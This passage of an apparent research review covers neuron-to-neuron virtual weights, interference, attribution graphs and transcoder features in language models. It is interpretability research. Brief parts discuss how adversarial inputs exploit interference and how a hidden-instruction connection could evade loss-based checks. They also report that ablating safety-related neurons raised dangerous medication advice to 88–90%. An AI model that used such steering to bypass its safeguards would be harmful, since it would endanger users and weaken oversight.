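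The replication also tested whether interference weights do harm as a group. Arora and colleagues trained a method to rank the virtual weights by usefulness, then removed the lowest-ranked ones together. For some cutoffs, this reduced the toy model's loss below its level with all weights in place, so some of the weights were harmful in that model.

### When interference recurs across seeds

Comparing seeds is appealing because it requires neither an ideal model nor a threshold. But it only works if the arrangement of features is random, which may not be true with real data.

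In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. The networks arranged the classes differently for each seed when the inputs were independent, but nearly the same way across seeds when the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together.

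Image classifiers show the same consistency. The overlaps between every pair of class directions, such as "cat" and "dog", had correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 across seeds, depending on the dataset and the number of dimensions. Language also has many correlated features, so a weight that recurs across seeds could still be interference by the ideal-weight definition. Some of the recurring overlap may be useful, as in the example with two correlated features, but we can't identify which part by comparing seeds.

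We would also first have to match neurons between the two models, and a polysemantic neuron may not have a match.

### One weight for two features

The ideal-weight definition doesn't explain how a network gets from its ideal weights to its actual parameters. In 2023, Anthropic proposed that the ideal weights are simply added together in compressed form. If feature $i$ has direction $p_i$ in the earlier layer and feature $j$ has direction $q_j$ in the later one, the matrix between the layers would be

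$$W = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ji}\; q_j\, p_i^{\top}$$

Two connections, from $i$ to $j$ and from $k$ to $l$, then interfere in proportion to $(p_i \cdot p_k)(q_j \cdot q_l)$. If both dot products are negative, their product is positive, so the connections can reinforce each other.

The network from the previous section that doubles two opposed features is an exception to the sum, because its two connections reinforce each other and can share a single weight of 2. Olah and colleagues now suspect that in some cases compression is closer to taking a maximum than a sum. They say the features in the block-structured model share weights only partly, which is harder to describe.

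Sharing also complicates removing an interference weight. In the doubling network, each feature has a virtual weight of 2 to itself and $-2$ to the other. The $-2$ is interference under both definitions, since the ideal weight is 0 and removing the $-2$ changes nothing when the two features are never active together. But all four virtual weights come from the same parameter, so we can't delete the $-2$ and keep the 2. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* makes the general point that removing one virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original parameters. $\Delta L$ measures the effect of changing an expanded copy of the model, in which each connection has its own parameter.

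### Interference and adversarial examples

Interference weights are still part of the computation, and they may help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a model to make mistakes. Suppose 40 unrelated features each have an interference weight of 0.25 to a later unit. If an attacker finds a change that activates each of the 40 at a strength of 0.1, the unit receives $40 \times 0.1 \times 0.25 = 1$, which could be as much as it gets from the feature it is supposed to detect.

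Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks with different feature densities, and those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack. Training on attacked inputs reduced both the vulnerability and the superposition. In a comparison of two networks, the one without this training had about twice as much interference on average. They also studied ResNet18, a standard image classifier, but could not control its superposition directly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed its activations more accurately when it had been trained on attacked inputs. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, though the evidence is only indirect.

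Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. In their small networks, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed once there were as many dimensions as classes. In image classifiers with only two dimensions for ten classes, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also suppressed "horse" and strengthened "ship". The overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well, with an average correlation of 0.89 across attacks. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks could still succeed by pushing directly from one class towards another.

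If the hypothesis is even partly right, a weight that doesn't matter on ordinary data can determine the model's output under adversarial attack. The loss definition would not capture this, because $\Delta L$ is an average over whatever inputs the researchers choose.

### Whether alignment research can ignore interference

Olah and colleagues think interference probably matters much less for alignment, meaning whether a model has the goals its developers intended. Interference weights don't help the model lower its loss, and are mostly a side effect of limited space. They suggest that these weights would largely disappear if someone expanded the model to give every connection its own parameter and kept training it. Researchers could then study alignment using only the real weights, and add the interference back for questions where it matters, such as robustness to attack.

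They aren't fully convinced of this claim and say it needs serious scrutiny. They also think a great deal depends on it, because if interference can't be ignored, it may be impossible to understand a model as a whole from its weights.

The loss definition can discard dangerous behaviour along with the noise. Suppose a connection makes a model follow a hidden instruction that appears on one token in a million, and lowers the loss on that token by 5 nats, the standard unit of language-model loss. Averaged over all tokens, its $\Delta L$ is 0.000005, one-twentieth of the toy models' threshold. If the instruction never appears in the test data, $\Delta L$ is zero. The ideal-weight definition would count the connection as real, but nobody has the uncompressed model needed to apply it.

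Olah and colleagues say they have so far studied attribution graphs, which trace the connections active on one prompt at a time, mainly to avoid interference weights.

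## Neuron-to-neuron connections on a single prompt

Attribution graphs avoid much of the interference because most neurons are nearly inactive on any given token, so the virtual weights leaving them transmit almost nothing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer language model after replacing its MLP layers with a type of transcoder. The approach also works on a model's own neurons, without replacing the MLP layers.

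The graph is still large after inactive neurons are removed. If 5% of GPT-2 Small's neurons are noticeably active on a token, there are about 1.6 million connections between active neurons at that position. A readable graph also has to leave out connections that hardly affect the output.

### From virtual weights to attribution edges

An attribution edge measures how much of a later neuron's activation comes from an earlier neuron on a particular input. The earlier neuron contributes $(a_i/s)\,V_{ji}$ to the later one's pre-activation, $z_j$. To get from there to the activation, we can write the activation function as multiplication by a factor $\varphi_j$:

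$$a_j = \varphi_j\, z_j, \qquad \varphi_j = \frac{\sigma(z_j)}{z_j}$$

For a ReLU, this factor is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. Now hold $\varphi_j$ and $s$ fixed at the values they have on this prompt. Everything else is linear, so the edge is

$$E_{i \to j} = \varphi_j\, \frac{a_i}{s}\, V_{ji}$$

If $a_i$ is zero, so is the edge, however large the virtual weight. (Smooth activation functions rarely give exactly zero, so in practice researchers drop whatever falls below a cutoff.)

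An interference weight between two active neurons produces an edge. The edge belongs in the graph because the model added that contribution, but it can make the graph hard to read.

An edge also differs from the effect of removing the earlier neuron. In the example above with a ReLU neuron $p$, the edges from $a$ and $b$ are 3 and 1, but removing either neuron lowers $p$'s activation by 0.5.

### Gated neurons and the half rule

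For a gated neuron, let $g$ and $u$ again be the stream's dot products with the gate vector and with $w^{\text{in}}$. The activation is $c\,g\,u$, where $c$ is the sigmoid function of $g$, a number between 0 and 1. Even with $c$ frozen, two quantities that depend on the stream are still multiplying each other. If we multiply each source's activation by the gradient and add up the results, the total is $2cgu$, twice the actual activation. The half rule corrects this by halving the gradient:

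$$E_{i \to j} = \frac{c}{2}\,\frac{a_i}{s}\left(u\,V^{\text{gate}}_{ji} + g\,V^{\text{in}}_{ji}\right)$$

A source's share of a gated neuron's activation is its edge divided by the activation, which equals the average of its share of $g$ and its share of $u$. For example, if $g = 4$ and $u = 2$, the activation is about 7.9. A source that contributes 2 to $g$ and 0.5 to $u$ supplies half of $g$ and a quarter of $u$, so its share of the activation is 37.5% and its edge is about 2.9.

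The formula also shows why edges from one prompt can't describe the model as a whole. Suppose a source has a virtual weight of 1 to the gate and 0 to $w^{\text{in}}$. Its edge is positive on a prompt where $u$ is positive and negative on one where $u$ is negative, though its virtual weights are the same on both. Averaging edges over many prompts would partly cancel these positive and negative values.

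### Edges that pass through attention

A neuron can also contribute to a neuron at a later token position, through attention heads. If we freeze each head's attention weights as well, these paths become linear. For an ordinary neuron, the full edge from position $m$ to position $n$ is

$$E_{i(m) \to j(n)} = \varphi_j\, \frac{a_i(m)}{s}\left[\delta_{mn}V_{ji} + \sum_h \frac{A^h_{nm}}{s_h}\; w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot W^h_{OV}\, w^{\text{out}}_i + \dots\right]$$

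where $\delta_{mn}$ is 1 if the positions are the same and 0 otherwise, $s_h$ is the frozen divisor at the head's input, and the dots stand for paths through several heads in a row. The sum covers the heads between the two neurons. Only the first term in the brackets is the direct virtual weight, and it drops out whenever the neurons are at different positions.

Freezing the attention weights leaves out any influence on where a head attends, so these edges would miss the effect of the GPT-2 Medium neuron that switches off an attention head. The large errors that Baroni and colleagues measured for whole attention heads suggest that freezing $s$ also introduces error.

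### How well frozen factors predict real effects

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced this set of frozen factors and the half rule to interpretability research on language models, under the name relevance patching (RelP). The rules come from an older method for explaining neural networks. With these rules, a single backward pass scores every component of the model. They don't change the forward pass, so the model's output stays the same.

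Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on another prompt and reruns the rest of the model. It measures real effects but needs a separate run for each component. On 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives another an object, RelP's scores for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the patching results, compared with 0.006 for scores based on ordinary gradients. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs. These scores are for the outputs of whole layers, so they don't show how accurate the edges between single neurons are.

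### Few neurons control subject-verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues applied RelP to individual neurons and the edges between them. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. For instance, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The measure $m$ is the difference between the two words' output scores.

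For each of four sentence types, they ranked neurons using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and took the top $k$ as the circuit $C$. A neuron at two token positions counts twice. They then replaced the activation of every other neuron with its average over the dataset, and calculated the circuit's faithfulness on 40 new pairs:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

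Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and everything outside it has a faithfulness of 0.

Circuits made of activations inside the MLP were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. That comparison used integrated gradients, an older method that averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. RelP performed better and needed one backward pass instead of ten. With about 200 neurons, both the circuit and its complement came close to their ideal scores. The hundredfold difference also appeared in Gemma 2 2B.

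Many of the neurons had roles that fit the task. At the subject, one neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, and another in layer 19 has a negative activation on English plural subjects. At the last token before the verb, most of the important neurons are in very late layers and seem to concern the form of the verb.

Two features of the test make small circuits easier to find. Only neurons count as part of the circuit, so all the attention heads keep working. Setting the other neurons to their averages preserves whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to account for the difference between singular and plural. The ranking of the methods doesn't depend on the averages. It stayed the same when Arora and colleagues set the other neurons to zero instead, on data without singular-plural pairs.

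A measure based on two words may also miss much of the computation. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly from early layers, can reproduce the most likely part of its output distribution. Reproducing the full distribution may take many more neurons than choosing between "have" and "has".

Still, in an independent study, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced agreement in Pythia 1B to an even smaller circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, which captures most of the behaviour. The circuit also worked on other sentence types and on sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers used RelP only to suggest neurons, then tested those neurons by changing their activations.

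Their work also shows how to test a route through attention. They changed a neuron's activation and measured the effect on the output, then repeated the change while holding one head's input from that neuron's position fixed. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through the head. During training, many of the same neurons stayed important but the main head they acted through changed, so knowing which neurons matter doesn't tell us how they are connected.

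Direct neuron-to-neuron connections alone can account for little of subject-verb agreement. The subject and the verb are at different positions, so information about the subject's number has to pass through an attention head at some point.

### Testing the edges

An edge can be large and still be irrelevant to the output, so Arora and colleagues weighted each one by the importance of the neuron it feeds:

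$$\text{Flow}_{i \to j} = \frac{E_{i \to j}}{a_j}\; R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the later neuron's own RelP score for the output. If a neuron accounts for 2 units of the difference between "have" and "has", and one source supplies 37.5% of its activation, the flow along that edge is 0.75.

They compared two versions of the edges. A total-effect edge includes paths through other MLP neurons. If neuron 1 feeds neuron 2, which feeds neuron 3, there is an edge from neuron 1 to neuron 3 even when their virtual weight is zero, and the same influence is counted again in the two intermediate edges. A direct-effect edge excludes these paths by stopping the gradient at every MLP layer in between. It still includes paths through attention, so the name "direct" is slightly misleading.

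The test started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges. Arora and colleagues kept the edges with the largest flows and removed any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing edges. Direct-effect edges gave better circuits than total-effect edges or integrated gradients, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. Arora and colleagues describe this as 10% of the possible edges, but it is at least 20%.

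This is good evidence for separating direct from indirect influence, as virtual weights also do, but weaker evidence that the individual edges are right. The test deleted neurons that had lost all their edges. A neuron with even one remaining edge kept its full activation, so it could still influence neurons to which it no longer had an edge. A stricter test would cut each discarded connection while leaving both neurons in place.

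The graph is also still dense, with 100,000 edges among 1,000 neurons, or an average of 100 incoming edges per neuron. Even if every pair were connected, 100,000 edges would require at least 448 neurons, more than twice the 200 that gave near-perfect faithfulness when Arora and colleagues selected neurons by each neuron's own score. Nobody has shown that the task, which depends on few neurons, also depends on few connections between them.

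### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues next gave the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model can answer this in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. Earlier work with transcoders had found both steps in other models.

This time they traced the sum of the five highest output scores and kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of it. That left 257 neurons. From these, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

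| Group | Neurons | Example from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | "is" in statements about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

They tested each group by multiplying its neurons' activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, usually in the direction its label suggests. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. A factor as extreme as −4 can push a neuron well outside its normal range, so these results mainly show what the neurons can do.

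A test of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 is more convincing, because it used factors from 0 to 2 and covered 50 questions about different cities. Changing that one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. If the virtual weights into this neuron are readable, they would be a good place to look for the way the model selects a capital.

Arora and colleagues relied heavily on human judgment to select the circuit. They chose 23 neurons out of 257 and also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. Removing such neurons makes a graph easier to read, but they may supply a large part of other neurons' input. Shabalin and Piotrowski also filtered neurons by meaning when they used neuron graphs to look for signs of distress in Gemma 3 27B, but they used a language model to do it. A circuit selected this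 way will look more orderly than the full computation.

Changing the groups' activations shows that the "Dallas" and "Texas" neurons both affect the answer, but not that the two groups are connected, since the "Dallas" neurons could affect the answer without going through the "Texas" neurons. One way to check would be to suppress the "Dallas" neurons while holding the "Texas" neurons at their normal activations, and see how much of the suppression's effect on the answer disappears.

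Automatic descriptions of neurons can be misleading. In a separate experiment with 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues found neurons that mattered mainly when the sum ended in a particular digit. One of them, in layer 28, almost perfectly separates sums ending in 7 from all others, but its automatic description concerns years in texts about US presidents and historical timelines. Anyone using such descriptions to label the table of virtual weights would probably dismiss this neuron's connections to arithmetic neurons as interference.

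### Describing the neurons automatically

Sorting neurons by hand doesn't scale to thousands of prompts, so *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates it. It gives each neuron two profiles on each prompt. One records how much of the neuron's activation comes from each input token, and the other how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. *ADAG* groups neurons if both profiles are similar on average across the prompts where the neurons appear together. This tends to separate neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions.

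A language model then writes several descriptions of each group. A second model predicts the group's profiles from each description alone, and the pipeline keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real values. For the hand-picked groups in the Dallas circuit, an expert's descriptions of what activates them had an average correlation of 0.78, and the automatic ones 0.77. For descriptions of the groups' effects on the output, the automatic ones scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. The pipeline had an advantage here because it could choose the best of 20 attempts.

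On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero cut this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Without a group labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Most of the other groups had little effect on their own.

The results for addition were less encouraging. The pipeline sorted the neurons into 256 groups, and several of those active on 18 + 24 had sensible patterns. One was active mainly for sums near 40 or 140. But removing or doubling any single group didn't change the model's top answer. The calculation is probably spread over groups that can make up for one another, which a graph of separate contributions doesn't show.

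Arora and colleagues also analysed a prompt that gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about taking pills in 28% of responses. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that seemed to steer the model towards safe answers raised the rate to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%. Doubling the activations of a different group, which responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt, raised the rate of dangerous advice to 90%. Neuron graphs can therefore be of practical use even if the individual connections remain unclear.

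A simpler method seems to work for some of the same tasks. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model short descriptions of the units in a graph and asked it to group them. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the model found a group for the intermediate state or country. Those graphs used transcoder features from Gemma 2 2B, but Patel and colleagues also ran the method on raw neurons. The method costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph, while the same work takes a researcher one to two hours. For arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

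Patel and colleagues group neurons by their descriptions alone, while ADAG groups neurons whose links to the prompt and the output are similar. Neither pipeline uses the edges between neurons to form groups, so a well-labelled group is evidence about what its neurons do, but the edges between groups need to be tested separately.

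## Whether learned features give cleaner connections than neurons

When a neuron mixes several features, all of them contribute to each of its virtual weights. If this mixing causes part of the interference, connections between units that each represent one feature should have less of it. In the earlier triangle example, a neuron that writes $A+B$ has a virtual weight of $-\tfrac12$ to one that reads $A+C$, while a unit that writes only $A$ would have a virtual weight of 1 to one that reads only $A$.

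### The case for changing units

Dunefsky and colleagues found early evidence in favor of learned features using a task in which GPT-2 Small completes a span of years and should choose an end year later than the start. They took the 100 transcoder features and the 100 neurons in layer 10 whose activations varied most, then set all but the top $k$ of each to zero. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while many more neurons were needed to match it. The features also seemed to work by a simple mechanism, with each responding to years in a certain range and raising the scores of the years that follow.

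The advantage disappeared at the 24th feature, which raised all tokens' scores equally and sharply reduced performance. Choosing neurons by variance may also understate what they can do, since Arora and colleagues later found much smaller neuron circuits when they ranked neurons by their effect on the output.

Better units, such as learned features, can't remove the interference caused by the narrow residual stream, as Turner, Wu and Batson noted in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Gemma 3 4B has a 2,560-dimensional stream and 10,240 neurons per layer, and a typical transcoder for it has 262,144 features per layer. If two layers had one-to-one connections of strength 1, the bound derived earlier implies that the typical unwanted entry would be at least 0.017 for neurons and 0.020 for features. These minimums are similar, but the table of connections has 69 billion entries for features and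 105 million for neurons.

Learned features do reduce interference on a single prompt, because few are active. One widely used transcoder for this model has about 47 active features per token in a late layer. If these are equally strong and unrelated, their combined noise in a later unit is about $\sqrt{47/2560} \approx 0.14$ of a full-strength signal. With 5% of the neurons active, it would be 0.45. So learned features can make an attribution graph much cleaner without making the full table of virtual weights any easier to read.

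A transcoder only approximates the original MLP, so we can learn about the model from connections between the transcoder's features only if those features correspond to something in that MLP.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons. They call a feature $f$ a neuron feature if its encoder vector $e_f$ and decoder vector $d_f$ both match the same neuron $i$:

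$$\cos\!\left(e_f,\; w^{\text{in}}_i \pm w^{\text{gate}}_i\right) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\left(d_f,\; \pm w^{\text{out}}_i\right) > \tau$$

The plus and minus signs correspond to the neuron's positive and negative activations. The cutoff $\tau$ is usually 0.6 or 0.7. In Gemma 3 4B, a random vector's best match among a layer's 20,480 read directions would have a cosine of only about 0.08, so chance can't explain these matches. In most of the transcoders, neuron features also form a distinct cluster.

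Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. With a cutoff of 0.7, neuron features made up 14% to 59% of all feature activations in the second half of the layers. The average was 44%, and seven transcoders were above 50%. The paper also reports higher shares, measured at a single layer two-thirds of the way through each model with a cutoff of 0.6. By that measure, the share in one set of Gemma 3 transcoders rises from 58% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

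In one Gemma 3 4B transcoder, neuron features make up 7% of the features in the later layers but 53% of the activations, because they are active far more often than other features. They are still active only about a third as often as the neurons they match, so a neuron feature behaves roughly like its neuron with a higher threshold.

The overlap extends to at least one well-studied computation, addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which earlier research had traced to 28 neurons in layer 18. In one transcoder, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of the residual stream as these neurons, including 63 whose decoder vectors closely match one of the neurons' write vectors. Removing all 87 features cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

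They consider the other 24 features artifacts of incomplete training, because removing only those had no noticeable effect. But removing only the 63 close matches left accuracy at 75.2%, and removing the other 24 as well lowered it by another 45 percentage points, so the 24 evidently contribute something when the close matches are gone.

### Do the other features describe the MLP?

Shabalin and Piotrowski next tested how well each group of features matches what the MLP computes. They used the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each output coordinate for a small change in each input coordinate. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features:

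$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top}$$

Comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's is a relevant test for virtual weights, which depend on the same encoder and decoder vectors. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the two Jacobians, each flattened into a vector, was about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Across the late layers, an equal number of the most active neurons, with no training, did at least as well as the full transcoder.

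A feature that combines several active neurons can score as well on this test as a copy of one neuron, even though the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum over neurons. If $N$ neurons are active, with equal strength and perpendicular vectors, a copy of one and an even mixture of several both have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with the full Jacobian. The low score is therefore evidence against the other features, but only for small changes to the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions.

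They also trained pairs of transcoders for this layer that differed only in their random starting point. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had a feature with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both vectors.

| Features in the transcoder | Stable features | Stable features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

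In transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active on each token, making the transcoder about 30 times wider only roughly doubled the number of stable features. But a second design, in which each feature learns its own threshold, had about 67,000 stable features out of 262,000, and at most 13,000 of those were neuron features. The paper doesn't explain the other stable features, but they are the best candidates for real units that aren't neurons. Its claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP therefore seems too strong.

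In the fixed-number design, features that didn't match neurons also stayed close to their random starting directions. The median cosine between a feature's initial and final encoder vectors was 0.48, and many features had a cosine above 0.8. At 0.8, the component of the final vector perpendicular to the initial one is only 0.6 of the final vector's length. A virtual weight into such a feature would depend partly on the random initialization.

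In the last comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced whole MLP layers. They kept only the most active neurons on each token and trained a linear map to correct each layer's output. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original model's than those of models with transcoders, although the transcoders reproduced the layer outputs more accurately. Apparently, some of what a transcoder learns to reproduce has little effect on predictions.

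The neurons had an advantage in this comparison because the linear map was trained partly on the same measure of closeness. They did badly without the map. The result also doesn't validate the original table of virtual weights, because the map changes those weights. If $M$ is the map, each neuron effectively writes $M\,w^{\text{out}}_i$, and the virtual weight becomes $w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot M\,w^{\text{out}}_i$.

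### What single neurons miss

Neurons do well on standard tests of interpretability. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye et al., 2025) found that neurons could match learned features on common benchmarks if weak activations were ignored. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the single unit that best detected each of 113 properties, such as sentiment, toxicity or programming language. On average, the best neuron did better than the best transcoder feature in all eight models tested.

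These are mostly broad properties, and neurons do much worse on specific ones. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the single neuron and the single transcoder feature in the first six layers that best detected it, then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most activated each one. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the chosen transcoder features and none of the chosen neurons. Yet groups of eight neurons detected the phrases almost perfectly. Because the information is spread across several neurons, no single entry in a table of neuron connections would show how the phrase affects a later neuron.

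The size of the gap depends on the transcoder and the model. For Qwen 3 4B, one transcoder scored 21.7% and another 2.6%, compared with 0.6% for neurons. Neurons scored 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each layer into many small MLPs and runs only a few of them on each token. Such models have far more neurons per layer, so each neuron may be able to specialise more.

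A case study of the word "red" shows how neurons combine. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. Neuron 5039 responds to "red" but also to "transparent", neuron 7405 responds to colours in general, and neuron 10102 responds to similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". None of them is a "red" neuron, but one of the transcoders has features that respond only to "red". The decoder vector of one such feature is roughly a weighted sum of four neurons' write vectors. Because the dot product is linear, its virtual weight to a later neuron $j$ is roughly the same weighted sum:

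$$V_{j,\text{red}} \approx 0.49\,V_{j,5039} + 0.40\,V_{j,7405} + 0.21\,V_{j,10102} + 0.18\,V_{j,10100}$$

Here the four write vectors are scaled to the same length, and neuron 10100 responds to words like "rid" and "rip". A reader of the neuron table would have to know which columns to add and in what proportions. The sum only approximates the feature's decoder vector, with a cosine of 0.78. The remainder is 0.63 times as long as the decoder vector and can have connections of its own. Another transcoder's graph for this prompt had no separate "red" feature, only near-copies of the three neurons, so it isn't certain that the model uses such a unit.

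### Labelling graphs of neurons and features

If neurons are harder to understand than features, they should also be harder to label automatically. Patel and colleagues tested this by applying their grouping method to neuron graphs and transcoder graphs for the same 100 questions about capitals. The language model assigned 60.2% of transcoder features to a meaningful group, but only 21.6% of neurons.

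The percentages exaggerate the difference, because the neuron graphs were over three times as large. Patel and colleagues kept more neurons so that a similar number would end up in groups, and on average a neuron graph had 32 grouped neurons and a transcoder graph had 27 grouped features. But a neuron graph also had 116 ungrouped units, compared with 18 in a transcoder graph.

Some concepts were missing from the neuron graphs. In the prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont and the neuron graph didn't. The neurons may still have held this information, because the method describes each neuron from a few of the texts that activate it most and may have mislabelled some of them.

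### Splitting a neuron's weight vectors

Another approach keeps the neurons and splits their read and write vectors into parts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva do this with ROTATE, a method they present in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. Like computing a virtual weight, ROTATE needs only the model's parameters, without running the model on text.

ROTATE multiplies a weight vector by the output matrix $U$ to score every token in the vocabulary. If the vector represents one concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should have scores near the average. Kurtosis measures how strongly a distribution has this shape. Neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts tended to have high kurtosis. In Llama 2 7B, the median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

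To find a part of a vector $w$, ROTATE turns it into a new direction $v$ that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\!\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

The first term favours directions with high kurtosis, and the rest keeps $v$ close to $w$. The method then excludes the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, usually 50 times. The paper calls the resulting directions vocabulary channels. For one neuron in Gemma 2 2B, the channels of the gate vector included one for words like "until" and another for "negative".

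When Avrahamy and colleagues removed the channel of a neuron's gate vector that best matched an input, the neuron's activation fell to nearly zero on that input but barely changed on inputs that matched other channels. They also had a language model describe each channel and write new sentences to fit the description. For 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the layer, these sentences activated the neuron significantly more than unrelated ones. For the closest sparse autoencoder features, the figure was 33% to 49%. Repeated runs on 50 neurons produced similar channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

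Avrahamy and colleagues suggest using the method to study interactions between components. In the triangle example, it would ideally split $A+B$ into $A$ and $B$, and $A+C$ into $A$ and $C$. The virtual weight of $-\tfrac12$ then becomes four numbers that add up to it:

| | writes $A$ | writes $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| reads $A$ | 1 | −1/2 |
| reads $C$ | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The connection from $A$ to $A$ is now visible, though the other three entries are still interference. The vector $A+B$ also equals $-C$. ROTATE would choose between these descriptions by assuming that features correspond to sets of tokens, which excludes features with no clear link to the vocabulary, such as a token's position in the text.

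All of a neuron's output channels contribute whenever it is active, as Avrahamy and colleagues point out, so splitting the write vector doesn't make its parts act separately. The later neuron still receives the total of $-\tfrac12$ per unit of the earlier neuron's activation, whether $A$ or $B$ caused it. To tell those cases apart, we would also have to split the earlier neuron's read vector and check which of its channels matched the input.

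With 50 channels at each end, one virtual weight would become 2,500 numbers. These would also be less tidy than in the example, because the channels overlap. In the best setting from the paper's parameter search, the absolute cosine between two channels of the same vector averaged 0.22, about ten times the typical chance value. The channels left more than a quarter of the original vector's length unexplained.

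### Which neurons can serve as ends of a connection

Switching to learned features may gain little for strongly active neurons in later layers. Suppose two neurons in Gemma 3 4B have a connection with a cosine of 0.4, and a neuron feature matches each of them with a cosine of 0.7. If the unmatched parts are random, the connection between the features has a cosine of about $0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \approx 0.2$, give or take 0.02, which is half as strong but still obvious. A neuron connection of 0.05 would shrink to about 0.025, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Neuron features therefore support reading the strongest connections between late neurons, but they don't help with the many small weights.

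Both ends of a connection have to be usable, and only about a quarter of layer pairs lie entirely in the second half of a model. Labels based on strong activations also apply only when the neuron is strongly active. At lower activations, the virtual weight stays the same but may transmit a different feature.

In the first third of the layers, neuron features made up at most a third of the units in Shabalin and Piotrowski's attribution graphs, and their share usually fell further when only the most influential units were kept. In the last third of the layers, they made up about 40% or more for nearly every transcoder. This fits the earlier finding that early layers have more superposition. However, the share in early layers also depends on how the transcoder was trained, so a low share isn't a direct measure of superposition.

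Learned features may be most useful in these early layers. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B from their weights alone. This works best for features that respond to particular tokens, which are most common in early layers. The method finds few valid descriptions in layer 12, where almost all features depend on context. It finds more in later layers, but still fewer than in early ones.

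Features and neurons can be combined, because both read from and write to the same residual stream. The dot product of an early feature's decoder vector with a late neuron's read vector is also a virtual weight. A table of these weights would use each kind of unit where it seems to work best, but the early features would depend on how well the transcoder describes its layer.

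## Averaging connections over data

A virtual weight doesn't show whether its two units are ever active on the same token, and an attribution edge shows this for only one prompt. Averaging the edges over a large body of text gives each pair of units a single score for the whole model, and pairs that never interact get zero.

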